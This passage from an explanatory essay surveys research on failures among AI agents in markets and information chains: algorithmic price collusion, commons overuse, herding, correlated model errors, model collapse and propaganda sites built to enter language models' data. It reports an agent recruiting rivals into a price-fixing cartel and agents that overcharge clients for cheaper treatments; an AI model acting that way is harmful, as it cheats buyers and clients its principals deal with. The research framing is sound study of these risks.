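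*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether collusion survives when the sellers differ. The agents ran on the open model DeepSeek-R1. Each saw its own price, sales and profit but not the rule that turned prices into sales. The experimenters set an agent's patience by telling it how far ahead to plan, and varied how much it could see of its rivals' past prices.

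| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with full price data, one with little | 7% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| One large and one smaller version of the model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
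| Five patient agents | 3% |

Most of this fits the theory. Collusion weakens when one seller discounts the future or can't see a price cut. It also weakens as sellers multiply, although three agents managed a bigger markup than two. Size differences didn't help buyers, because the larger model set the price and the smaller one followed it. (Agents can also err in the opposite direction, as in the simulated market Agent Bazaar, where sellers fought price wars below cost.)

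Agents that can write to one another may collude explicitly rather than tacitly. In Vending-Bench Arena, a test by the company Andon Labs, several agents run competing vending machines at one location and can email each other. *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 recruited its three competitors into an explicit cartel that fixed prices at $2.50 for standard items and $3 for water. The instructions had told each agent to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, so the result is better evidence of what a capable agent will do under that order than of how often a shop's agent would propose a cartel unprompted.

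### Whether the results leave the laboratory

Critics of these experiments object that the markets are too simple, the competing agents too alike and the results too sensitive to wording.

The objection about wording is partly right. Fish and colleagues found that small changes to the instructions changed prices, but prices stayed above the competitive level in every version they compared. Keppo and colleagues found that agents also respond to an explicit instruction to avoid collusion. That finding is more encouraging for a regulator than for the clinic, because the wholesaler would have to write the instruction and earns more by leaving it out.

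The table above gives good support to the objection about identical agents, since most kinds of difference between agents cut the markup by half or more. But real sellers might not differ in those ways. Wholesalers may well buy the same pricing tool, receive the same market data from its vendor and give it the same goal.

The experiments are simpler than real markets, which have new entrants, private discounts and buyers who bargain. In Keppo and colleagues' experiment, the markup nearly vanished with five sellers, so the clinic's twenty wholesalers are unlikely to collude unless something else, such as shared software, links their prices. Collusion is a more realistic danger when a buyer has only two or three sellers within reach.

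The best field evidence comes from such small markets. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied German petrol stations, which must report every price change to a public database. Pricing software became widely available in 2017, but no register shows which stations bought it, so the researchers inferred adoption from sudden changes in a station's behaviour, such as more price changes a day and faster responses to rivals. A station that expects good business may be more likely to buy the software, so they predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's other stations that had adopted, since a decision at headquarters has little to do with conditions on one street.

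In the version of the study that circulated in 2020, adoption raised the average margin by 9% at stations with competitors and had no clear effect at stations without any. In markets with two stations, margins didn't change if only one adopted but rose by 28% if both did, so a margin of 10 cents a litre would become 12.8 cents. The rise began about a year after both had adopted. The version published in 2024 found the same pattern in markets with three stations.

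The comparison between one adopter and two makes better demand forecasting an unlikely innocent explanation, because it should have helped a lone station as well. The year's delay suggests that the software was learning, or perhaps that managers were discovering what it could do. The researchers had price data but not the code, so they can't tell whether the programs learned to punish price cuts or followed a rule that a person wrote. An authority that wants to bring a case would need to know which, though it makes no difference to drivers.

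### A lake with five fishers

A commons is a resource that many can use, but each use leaves less for others, such as a fishery or a shared pool of computing capacity. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines overuse among agents as a situation in which each agent's request is sensible on its own, the requests together exceed the capacity, and a different allocation would have served everyone.

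For example, suppose five agents fish once a month in a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. Whatever they leave then doubles, up to 100 tons. If they take a total of 50 tons from a full lake, the remaining 50 grow back to 100, and they can repeat this forever.

| Each agent tries to take | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Catch per agent in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tons | 10 | 10 | 10 | 120 tons |
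| 12 tons | 12 | 12 | 8 (lake empty) | 32 tons |
| 20 tons | 20 (lake empty) | 0 | 0 | 20 tons |

If each agent takes 2 tons too many each month, the group loses almost three-quarters of its year's catch. Yet each agent has a reason to overfish. If one takes 20 tons in the first month while the others take 10 each, 40 tons are left, which grow to 80. To get back to 100, the group must limit the next month's catch to 30 tons instead of 50. If all five share that cut equally, the greedy agent gains 10 tons and loses 4, while the other four lose 16 between them.

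These rules come from GovSim, which Piatti, Jin and colleagues built for *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) to test groups of five agents running on the same model. The agents fished privately, saw everyone's catch and then talked. Two other versions replaced the lake with a pasture and a polluted river but used the same arithmetic. A group survived if the resource lasted twelve months.

Piatti and colleagues gave groups of agents a shared resource and instructions that deliberately encouraged neither greed nor cooperation. Most groups still failed to sustain the resource, and many models emptied it in the first month, before they had a chance to talk. GPT-4o did best, surviving in 53.3% of runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 46.7% and GPT-4-turbo with 40%. Adding a selfish newcomer to an established GPT-4o group reduced survival to 33.3%. Overuse was 21% lower when agents could talk than when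 they couldn't.

Agents did much better when given one added sentence, which said that the resource would shrink next month if everyone took more than a stated amount. Piatti and colleagues present this as universalisation, the moral habit of asking what would happen if everybody did the same. But the sentence also tells agents the sustainable amount, so some of the improvement could come from their not having to calculate it.

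*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the lake experiment with three runs per model, and the same models passed and failed as in the original. DeepSeek-V3, a newer model, kept the lake healthy for all twelve months. GPT-4o-mini emptied the lake in the first month without the extra sentence but survived the year with it.

The replication also tested groups that mixed models. Four DeepSeek-V3 agents could persuade a single GPT-4o-mini agent to fish less, but with two GPT-4o-mini agents only a third of groups lasted the year, and with three the lake was empty after a month. Curvo and colleagues also reversed the story by having agents clear rubbish from a shared house, and almost every model did well, although the mathematics was the same. A good result in one story is therefore weak evidence of how a model will do in another.

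### Scarcity and short horizons

Newer models still have this problem. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) tested eight models from four providers, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, on a harsher version of the lake game. Each agent needed 7 units a month to stay in the game. Even when the lake could comfortably feed every agent, only 52.5% of groups completed twelve rounds without any agent starving. Letting the agents write and vote on binding rules raised this to 75%, but the gain was no longer statistically significant after Rehm corrected for multiple tests.

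When the lake couldn't feed all five agents, all five survived in only 2.5% of groups with rules and in none without. The agents often drafted laws that would have removed one member to save the rest, then voted them down. In a separate test, Rehm took a law with a removal clause that one group had enacted and varied when the clause would take effect. The law passed 8% of the time when it removed an agent immediately and the preview named that agent, and 55% of the time when the removal came in a later round and the preview showed no effect.

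An experiment with a shared energy store suggests that AI agents can drain a common resource even when private and common interests don't clash. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) gave four copies of a model the job of keeping their own electricity running. The copies could draw on a reserve that refilled fastest at a medium level, and they couldn't communicate. Copies of GPT, Gemini and Grok models all preserved the reserve as long as demand didn't exceed its fastest refill rate. When demand was 20% above that rate, they took five to seven rounds to draw the reserve below its fastest-refilling level, which left less power later for all of them.

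Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues then calculated that purely selfish agents would have sustained the reserve if they gave next round's service 95% of the weight of this round's. The language models behaved like selfish agents that gave future service much less weight, so better planning by each agent might have prevented some of the loss without any change in incentives. The loss is therefore a less pure example of market failure than the lake.

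However, more sophisticated agents can leave the group worse off. Johnson (2026) found this in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, which studied agents that decide independently whether to use a shared resource without knowing its limit.

### When every buyer switches at once

Markets can also fail because many agents make the same choice at once. Suppose 100 clinics use the same purchasing agent and each needs 1,000 boxes of gloves a month. Two wholesalers can supply 60,000 boxes each, which is more than enough. Each wholesaler raises its price by one cent for every 1,000 boxes ordered above 50,000, and lowers it at the same rate when orders fall below 50,000. Each clinic's agent buys from the cheaper wholesaler and learns of a shortage only on delivery day.

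| Month | Price at A | Price at B | Orders to A | Orders to B | Boxes not delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $8.00 | $8.10 | 100,000 | 0 | 40,000 |
| 2 | $8.50 | $7.60 | 0 | 100,000 | 40,000 |
| 3 | $8.00 | $8.10 | 100,000 | 0 | 40,000 |

The cycle never ends, and every month 40 clinics' worth of glove orders go unfilled while the other wholesaler's warehouse stays full. This happens because the agents all apply the same sensible rule to the same prices, even though none of them copies another. Agents that share a false belief can cause a similar rush, but these prices are accurate. If the clinics started out evenly split and only ten, picked at random, reconsidered their supplier each month, orders to each wholesaler would stay at roughly 44,000 to 56,000 boxes and every clinic would get gloves.

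A simulated freight market produced a result close to the first month of this table. In *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), fifty agents hired trucks from twenty carriers for thirty days. On the first day, GPT agents sent 34 to 38 of their 50 requests to one carrier, which could serve only a few of them. Agents running on Claude and Gemini also favoured that carrier.

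The market then corrected itself in part. The crowded carrier raised its price and turned loads away, and newcomers without any ratings got work they wouldn't otherwise have had. Three results are useful to a designer:

- For two of the three companies' models, demand became much more concentrated once each agent could see more than about ten carriers. Claude agents showed no such rise.
- Mixing models from different companies had no clear effect, which isn't surprising if they all like the same carrier. Diversity of models may do more against attacks than against crowding.
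- Showing each carrier's remaining capacity cut concentration by a third and doubled the shippers' gains.

Could smarter agents work out that the others will rush to the same place? Identical agents have trouble doing this even in principle. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, note that if N agents choose independently among K targets with the same probabilities, the chance that all choose differently is at most

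$$\left(1-\frac{1}{K}\right)\left(1-\frac{2}{K}\right)\cdots\left(1-\frac{N-1}{K}\right)$$

If five clinics' agents each pick one of twenty wholesalers completely at random, the chance that they all pick different ones is 58%. Real agents do worse because they favour whichever target stands out. In one test, two copies of a model had to divide eight balls between them without communicating. With randomness switched off, they never succeeded, because they chose the same ball and then, after the collision, changed their choices in the same way. Asking each copy to predict the other's choice helped somewhat, but in tasks like this the predictions were right only about 30% of the time.

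A better model can become a handicap once many agents use it. Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026), in *Crowded at the Frontier*, used the minority game, in which every player picks one of two sides and the less crowded side wins. Suppose ordinary agents choose side A 60% of the time, while stronger agents notice this and choose B 80% of the time. If f is the share of stronger agents, the sides are equally crowded on average when the ordinary agents' surplus on A equals the stronger agents' surplus on B, so 0.2(1 − f) = 0.6f and f = 0.25. When f is higher than that, B is more crowded and the stronger agents usually lose.

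A pilot with eleven agents roughly followed this pattern. One copy of Gemini 3.1 Pro among ten copies of a smaller model had a slight advantage, two or three copies had none, and six copies did worse than the weaker agents. The exact tipping point means little because the pilot used so few agents and only one pair of models. Chong and colleagues also gave each agent a private random number to help it act differently from the others, but the agents mostly ignored it.

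Agents can also bunch their orders in time. In *MANGO Arena* (2026), a simulated supply chain, one retailer's agent ordered 0, 18, 18, 18, 12, 0, 0, 24, 24, 0, 12 and 0 units in successive periods. Orders by the language-model retailers varied 7 to 25 times as much as customer demand. Orders under a standard restocking rule varied 6 to 7 times as much as demand, so the agents worsened an existing problem.

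### The Flash Crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by several per cent within minutes and recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. Staff of the two market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, reconstructed the events in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). The programs involved were far simpler than today's agents, but the case clearly shows how automated traders can amplify one another's moves.

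Investors were already nervous about Greek debt. At 2:32 p.m. a large investment firm started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which track the S&P 500 share index and were worth about $4.1 billion in total. The firm set the program to sell an amount equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

That rule treats high volume as a sign of many willing buyers, which it usually is. In this case, fast trading firms bought many of the contracts and then began to sell them, largely to one another. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but together added only about 200 to their holdings. These trades counted as volume, so the selling program sped up although real buyers had become scarce.

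At 2:45:28 an automatic pause stopped trading in the contract for five seconds, and the price then began to recover. Meanwhile, the disruption had spread to individual shares. Many automated trading firms had withdrawn after the sharp price moves, which was prudent for each firm but left almost no buyers. Over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities went through at prices at least 60% away from those a few minutes earlier, some at a penny or less. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

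This account of the crash involves no wrongdoing, but in 2015 American authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader working from London, with spoofing the same contract. He pleaded guilty the following year. The regulator alleged that on the day of the crash his fake sell orders were worth $170 million to $200 million and made up 20–29% of all sell orders on the book. Those orders would have made the market look weaker than it was.

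How much Sarao's orders contributed to the crash is still disputed. He had withdrawn them a few minutes before the steepest fall, and he had used similar methods on many other days without causing a crash. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2017), in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction*, consider it highly unlikely that his orders caused it. The authorities argued that he had added to an imbalance that made the market fragile. Both positions can be partly true, so it is unclear whether the harm would have stopped without him. But without the volume rule and the rush to leave the market, his orders would probably have been a minor fraud.

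The selling program isn't a complete explanation either. It kept selling until about 2:51, while prices were already rising again, so its orders alone can't have determined the market's direction.

### Language models in a double auction

Most stock exchanges are double auctions, in which buyers raise their bids and sellers lower their asking prices until a bid meets an asking price. The economist Vernon Smith showed in 1962 that people who know only their own price limits quickly find the price that balances supply and demand. Struski, Swistak and colleagues repeated his experiment with language models in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026).

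Eleven buyers and eleven sellers each had a private price limit between $0.75 and $3.25. A buyer with a limit of $3.25, for example, gained $1.25 by paying $2. At the balancing price of $2, six trades should happen, for a total gain of $7.50. Struski and colleagues ran ten markets per model, each for five rounds.

| Traders | Share of possible gains, round 1 | Share of possible gains, round 5 | Spread of prices around $2, round 1 | Spread of prices around $2, round 5 |
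|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 72% | 25% | 28% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 67% | 20% | 16% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 79% | 91% | 28% | 12% |
| People in 1962 | – | – | 12% | 3.5% |

Only the smallest model moved steadily towards the balancing price, and more slowly than people had. In their worst round, the GPT-5.4 traders made $2.70 of a possible $7.50 in gains, or 36%. They kept improving their offers by one cent and waiting for the other side to give way, and the round often ended before they had traded. Gemini agents would accept a gap of about 50 cents between the best bid and the best asking price to make a deal.

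These agents aren't misaligned in any obvious sense, since each was trying to maximise its profit as instructed. They gave too much weight to getting a slightly better price, relative to the risk of no sale. The human figures come from a single session, and Struski and colleagues acknowledge that a longer round might have allowed more trades. But delay is also harmful, because a price that takes longer to settle is a poorer guide for everyone else.

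The result also makes evidence of collusion harder to interpret. Researchers usually infer collusion from prices above the competitive level. If language-model traders often miss that level when they aren't colluding, a high price alone is weak evidence of collusion. Keppo and colleagues largely avoid this problem because their short-sighted agents priced competitively in the same market.

### Learning traders and lasting stress

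Some traders may also prolong a period of losses more than others. In *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues (2026) trained three kinds of trading agent on hourly prices of three cryptocurrencies. They rewarded "rational" agents for steady returns, "herd-followers" for going along with recent price moves, and "manipulators" for trading often with little regard for the future. An hour counted as stressful if the agent's own strategy lost more than 2%.

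Herd-followers had the most stress episodes, but these were short, while manipulators had the fewest and longest. A rule that counts bad hours would therefore rate the manipulators best.

The evidence for that ranking is limited. Each agent traded alone against recorded prices that it couldn't move, so the figures show how much each strategy lost, not how much it harmed the market. The "manipulators" couldn't manipulate prices, and their reward only imitated real manipulators' preference for rapid trading. The researchers also did only one training run per set-up and judged it by eye, and two of the rational agents stopped trading.

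For the effect on the market, Aldridge (2026), in *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets*, offers a mathematical model. Each period's price change is a push from traders plus random news. Herd-followers push in the direction of the last change, and contrarians push against it. If the push is as large as a typical piece of news, then with herd-followers a fall follows a fall 84% of the time, so that

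$$\text{average length of a decline} = \frac{1}{1-0.84} \approx 6.3 \text{ periods}$$

With contrarians the chance is 16% and a decline lasts 1.2 periods on average, but both markets have the same volatility and the same number of falling periods. A regulator who watches only volatility or trading volume can't tell them apart and has to look at whether moves tend to repeat. Herd-followers lengthen everybody else's bad spells, although their own were short.

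In the model, profit-seeking agents never calm the market by betting against the herd, because they earn more by trading just ahead of it. Market makers, firms that earn a small margin for always being ready to buy and sell, do calm it, but they lose money when trends persist. Once enough capital follows the trend, they all leave together, and they return only after that capital has dropped well below the level at which they left. In Aldridge's numerical example, they leave at 0.51 units and return below 0.21. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (2026) likewise warns that market makers that learn may withdraw at the same moment under stress, much as the automated firms did in 2010.

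Real prices don't yet show the herding that this model describes. In the cryptocurrency data, Aldridge found no significant tendency for hourly moves to repeat. Bad hours did cluster slightly, but only because calm and turbulent periods each tend to last. Experimental results are mixed. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) reports that in tests by the US Federal Reserve, language-model agents herded less than people and relied mostly on their own information, whereas in other simulated markets similar prompts led to similar trades. None of the studies it reviewed had measured herding among agents that trade in live markets.

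## How information loses quality among agents

In April, the clinic's agent relied on copied ratings and bought gloves that tore, although nobody had attacked the clinic. Information often loses quality among agents in ordinary ways like this, but someone who understands the process can usually exploit it.

### Sellers who know more than buyers

The wholesaler may well have known in April that its gloves were poor. The economist George Akerlof showed in 1970 that when sellers know more about quality than buyers do, the market can collapse even if nobody lies. His example was used cars, but the argument applies equally to gloves. Researchers have since turned his example into a simulated market for AI agents.

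Suppose the quality q of a box is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A box is worth q to its wholesaler and 1.5q to the clinic, in units of $10. Only the wholesaler knows q. At a price p, wholesalers sell only boxes that are worth less than p to them, so the average quality on sale is p/2, and the clinic can expect a box to be worth

$$1.5 \times \frac{p}{2} = 0.75p$$

At $8, the average box on sale is worth only $6 to the clinic. If the clinic offers $6, the wholesalers with the best remaining gloves withdraw, and the average box is then worth only $4.50 to it. The clinic would overpay at every price, so nothing sells, even though every box is worth more to the clinic than to its owner. This is adverse selection, and it can happen without an attacker. Gloves would still sell if the clinic valued them at more than twice what they are worth to wholesalers.

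Inspecting the gloves before buying would solve the problem, but with some services the client can't judge what it needed even after paying. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) simulated such a market with agents running on GPT-5.1. Four experts competed for four clients, each of whom had a big or a small problem with equal probability. Solving it was worth $10 to the client, and a client who stayed out of the market got $1.60. The expert knew which problem the client had. A thorough treatment cost the expert $6 and solved either problem, while a basic one cost $2 and solved only the small problem. In the simplest version of the market, nothing stopped an expert from charging the thorough price for the basic treatment.

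When the agents met only once, this market collapsed. Experts without special instructions always planned to cheat in this way, and on average they asked $8 for the thorough treatment. A client who paid $8 and got the basic treatment would lose $3 on average, so clients were right not to buy, and none did. The possibility of cheating stopped trade before anyone had cheated. When a rule made experts solve the problem, every client bought. Experts still overcharged, but this only moved money from clients to experts.

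Over 16 rounds, prices fell and nearly all clients took part, but the cheating continued. Erlei and Meub found that clients looked at how low prices were, not at which treatment earned the expert more. Letting clients recognise experts from earlier rounds raised the market's total income from about $15 to $20 a round, out of a possible $24, when the experts were default ones. When experts were told to maximise their own payoff, it cut the total from about $15 to $10 and left clients with less than if they had stayed out of the market.

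Telling experts to care about fairness or about the joint payoff removed most of the cheating. But the expert's principal writes those instructions, and experts that maximised the joint payoff lost money. All the agents ran on the same model, so other models may haggle or cheat differently. Reputation helped more consistently in human experiments with the same rules, so the safest lesson for the clinic is that ratings and repeat business may discipline agents less than they discipline people.

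### When copying is rational

Buyers who can't judge quality often look at what other buyers did. This can be sensible for each buyer and still leave most of what they know as a group unused.

Suppose the agents of 100 clinics decide one after another whether to buy a new brand of gloves, which is equally likely to be good or bad. Each agent tests a sample, and the test is right 70% of the time. Agents can see earlier decisions but not earlier test results. If the evidence is evenly balanced, an agent follows its own test.

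The first agent does what its test indicates. So does the second, because if its test disagrees with the first agent's decision, the evidence is balanced. Now suppose both bought, and the third agent's test says the gloves are bad. The third agent can work out that the first two tests were favourable, so the odds that the gloves are good are

$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.7 \times 0.3}{0.3 \times 0.3 \times 0.7} = \frac{0.147}{0.063} = \frac{7}{3}$$

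That is a 70% chance that the gloves are good, so the agent buys despite its own unfavourable test. It would also have bought after a favourable test, so the fourth agent learns nothing from its decision. The fourth agent is therefore in the same position as the third, and so is every agent after it. The survey *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) defines this situation, in which an agent's best action doesn't depend on its private information, as an information cascade.

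The first two tests are both right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time. Otherwise they disagree, and the process starts again with the next two agents. The chance of ending in a wrong cascade is therefore 0.09/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 16%. If the 100 agents had published their test results and followed the majority, they would have been wrong less than once in 10,000 times.

A cascade that rests on two tests is also easy to disturb. If someone publishes one contrary test result, the lead shrinks from two tests to one, and the next agent's own test matters again. Sharing evidence is therefore much more useful than sharing decisions.

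A cascade can start without an attacker, but an attacker needs far fewer fake identities to exploit one. The seller that needed 160 fake accounts to lift its rating needs only two fake buyers to start a cascade, if they come first and nobody suspects them. *Impact of Fake Agents on Information Cascades* (2020) shows that when rational agents know some buyers are fakes who always buy, they should give each purchase less weight but still give each refusal its full weight.

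*Interacting Large Language Model Agents. Interpretable Models and Social Learning* (2024) proves that language-model agents will herd after a finite number of decisions if they update their beliefs by the rules of probability. Real agents may copy each other for other reasons, so experiments are more informative.

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) adapted a well-known experiment in which people chose among unfamiliar songs. The new version used 13 models and 168,480 agents. Each agent saw 48 song titles, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. Some agents worked alone, while others were placed in one of several separate "worlds" and saw how many recommendations each song had already received there. The counts in every world started from zero.

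Seeing the counts moved every model's recommendations away from what its agents chose alone. When the songs appeared in random order, the shift was about nine times as large as it was among people, and when the most popular songs came first, it was four times as large. In the popularity-ordered worlds, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later success better than its appeal to agents working alone did. People's choices moved back towards the songs' own appeal in 15 of 16 worlds, but the models' choices did not do so consistently.

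More capable models copied less, and GPT-5 came close to the human level. The comparison with people is rough, because people heard the songs and agents only read lyrics. Taste in songs also has no right answer, so the experiment can't measure how often copying makes agents wrong. It does show that a popularity count produced by such agents is less informative about the songs than it seems, since the same songs ended up with different rankings in different worlds.

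### Many agents, few opinions

Agents that never see one another's answers can still make the same mistakes, even if they run on different models, because those models may have learned from the same text. Suppose n agents each give an answer with variance v, and any two answers have correlation r. The average of the n answers has variance

$$\frac{nv + n(n-1)rv}{n^2} = \frac{v\,[1+(n-1)r]}{n}$$

The average of m independent answers would have variance v/m. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) sets the two equal to find how many independent answers the n agents are worth:

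$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

With 100 agents and r = 0.5, this is 100/50.5, or about two. Adding 900 more agents barely changes the number, because it can never exceed 1/r.

Several measurements suggest that real correlations are about this high. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) had models classify software packages, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models' forecasts of future events, and *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) examined trading signals.

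| Source | Models or signals | Correlation | Worth this many independent ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* | 5 | 0.52 | 1.6 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | 3 | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| *Unanimously Bullish* | 3 | 0.96 | 1.03 |

The software figure measures how much the models' answers agree, whether right or wrong, so it may overstate how much their errors overlap. The other three figures concern errors. For comparison, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* puts the usual correlation between human forecasters' errors at 0.1 to 0.3.

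Correlated errors make agreement misleading. When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were right 91% of the time, but nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never have all been wrong together. The panel did no better than its best member. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar result for 15 models, whose majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions. When several models got a question wrong, on average 87% of them chose the same wrong option.

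Better models may not help. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that when two were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one set of tests and 60% on another. The more accurate the models, the more their errors overlapped. Stronger models copied one another less in the song experiment, but when they err, they are more likely to make the same mistake without copying.

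The formula describes how much an average varies, but a majority vote can do better or worse than it suggests. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) gives an example in which all agents repeat one common answer with probability r and otherwise answer independently. If there are 100 agents, each right 70% of the time, and r = 0.5, then half the time they all give the same answer, and the majority is right in 70% of those cases. In the other half, the majority is almost always right, which brings its overall accuracy to about 85%. Two independent agents, with a coin toss to settle ties, would be right only 70% of the time. A designer therefore needs to know when agents fail together as well as how often.

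All of this can happen without an attacker. For the clinic, asking five models about a brand of gloves is a poor substitute for one laboratory test, because the test can be wrong for different reasons than the models.

### What eight rewrites do to a news story

Information can also get worse as it passes between agents. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, measured this with 100 BuzzFeed news articles. GPT-4 wrote ten factual questions and answers for each article. GPT-3.5 then rewrote the article repeatedly in different styles, such as for teenagers or with humour. After each rewrite, a fresh copy of GPT-3.5 tried to answer the questions from the new text, and GPT-4 marked the answers.

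At first GPT-3.5 answered about 96% of the questions correctly, but by the eighth rewrite it got fewer than 60% right. If every rewrite destroyed the same share of the answers that were still recoverable, that share would be about 6%. A single rewrite therefore looks harmless, and anyone who checks only one step would find the problem hard to notice.

The headline figure makes the result look stronger than it is. The task was to change a story's style, and a funny version may reasonably leave out a date. A wrong answer can mean that the fact was missing, that the text had become false, or that GPT-3.5 misread it. These models are also several generations old.

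Newer models can pass on facts almost perfectly when that is their task. *Faithful, Not Corrective* (Zeng, 2026) gave a chain of agents a short work briefing containing twelve facts, which each agent had to restate in full for the next. With a strong model, at least 97.3% of the facts survived six handovers in all five formats the agents used. With a very small model, 61% to 82% survived, depending on the format.

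In chains that used the small model, Zeng also changed one person's name halfway through. The wrong name survived to the end in 83–100% of chains, as expected, since nothing else in the message revealed the right name. So a better model preserves true and false claims equally well, and a mistake at the start of a chain has to be caught there or by checking the source.

Most ordinary work falls between these two experiments, with agents summarising, translating and combining what they read. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) found that distortion builds up in chains of translation, and does so faster when more languages and models are involved. Readers may not notice the distortion. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), people found texts that had passed through 100 AI retellings more polished and credible than the originals, although the retold texts contained less accurate information. The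 clinic's agent could have the same problem if it reads a well-written summary of summaries of a glove test. Retelling can distort information without an attacker, but if someone plants a false claim early in the chain, every later agent that faithfully repeats it helps to spread it.

### Models that learn from models

Much of the text that agents produce ends up on the web, where developers collect it to train new models. Models that learn from the output of earlier models can progressively lose quality, which is called model collapse.

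Rare facts usually disappear first. Suppose one glove report in 100 mentions a certain allergy, and a simple model learns from 100 reports picked at random. The chance that none of them mentions the allergy is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. If that happens, the model never writes about the allergy, and a second model that learns only from the first one's reports cannot recover it. Real models learn from far more text, but they also need to retain far rarer facts.

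Random gaps like this are one source of error. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) adds two others: a model may be unable to represent everything in its data, and training may not find the best version of the model. The review concludes that collapse is inevitable if models train only on synthetic data (data that other models generated).

Developers rarely do that, so it matters more what happens when they keep real data in the mix. In the glove example, fresh reports from nurses would put the allergy back into the data. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites work by Gerstgrasser and others showing that results differ sharply depending on whether developers replace the old data with new synthetic data or add to it. When they add to it and keep the real data, errors can level off instead of growing without limit.

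Adding data is a good but incomplete answer to model collapse. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) describes a dispute over whether it prevents collapse or only delays it, and cites a result in which collapse persists even with mixed data. Part of the disagreement comes from how collapse is defined. One common description is that the model has become useless. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) uses a stricter test, under which a model has collapsed if it does significantly worse than one trained on the same amount of natural data. A model whose errors level off at a high value has collapsed only under the stricter test.

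The share of real data matters as well as its presence. In experiments with diffusion models, which are mostly used to generate images, *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) found that errors kept building up when only 10% of each round's data was fresh and real. New real text keeps appearing on the web, but synthetic text may appear faster. *ForTIFAI* (2025) bases its tests on this case and points out that new real data is the main reason to train a new model.

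### Who pays for the glove test?

Agents get information from web searches as well as from their models' training, and search results can fill up with AI-written pages long before a new model trains on them. Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, collected ten web pages for each of 1,000 questions, then gradually added 20 pages per question that a small model had composed from the originals. Once the synthetic pages made up two-thirds of the total, they filled about 80% of the top ten search results.

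About 68% of answers were correct at the start and 68–70% at the end, depending on the ranking method. The synthetic pages were right more often than the originals because each drew on several of them. But they added no new observations, so an agent that finds eight pages in agreement may be reading eight versions of the same two sources, which is another case of correlated errors.

Someone still has to make the original observation, and agents may weaken the incentive to do so. Suppose a laboratory spends $5,000 testing gloves, publishes the results, and earns 10 cents in advertising from each of 80,000 readers, or $8,000. If 60% of those readers get the answer from an agent instead of visiting, the income falls to $3,200 and the laboratory stops testing. Agents can then go on quoting the last test for years while manufacturers change their gloves. The readers did nothing wrong, and together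 they would gladly have paid the $5,000. This information failure therefore results from an economic failure, and it doesn't require an attacker either.

The 60% has some basis. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), by an organisation that studies disinformation, reports that 60% of searches now end without a click. That figure doesn't show how many of those visits were lost to AI answers, or how many publishers have cut back as a result. A laboratory might also sell its results directly to the companies that run agents. The mechanism is plausible, but there is still little evidence of how large the effect is.

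### Flooding the web on purpose

Some publishers fill the web with text so that AI systems will read it. This mechanism does need an attacker. The text usually contains only claims that the publisher wants agents to believe, without the hidden commands used in prompt injection.

The best-known case is the Pravda network, a group of more than 190 websites that spread pro-Russian propaganda. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), it published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently more to get into language models' training data than to reach people. InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026), a summary of a Bloomberg investigation, cites leaked documents in which a Russian agency planned some 200,000 web pages aimed at Germany and several sites made to look like Wikipedia. At least three such sites went online before their hosting company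 blocked them.

How well this works is disputed, because studies have produced very different numbers:

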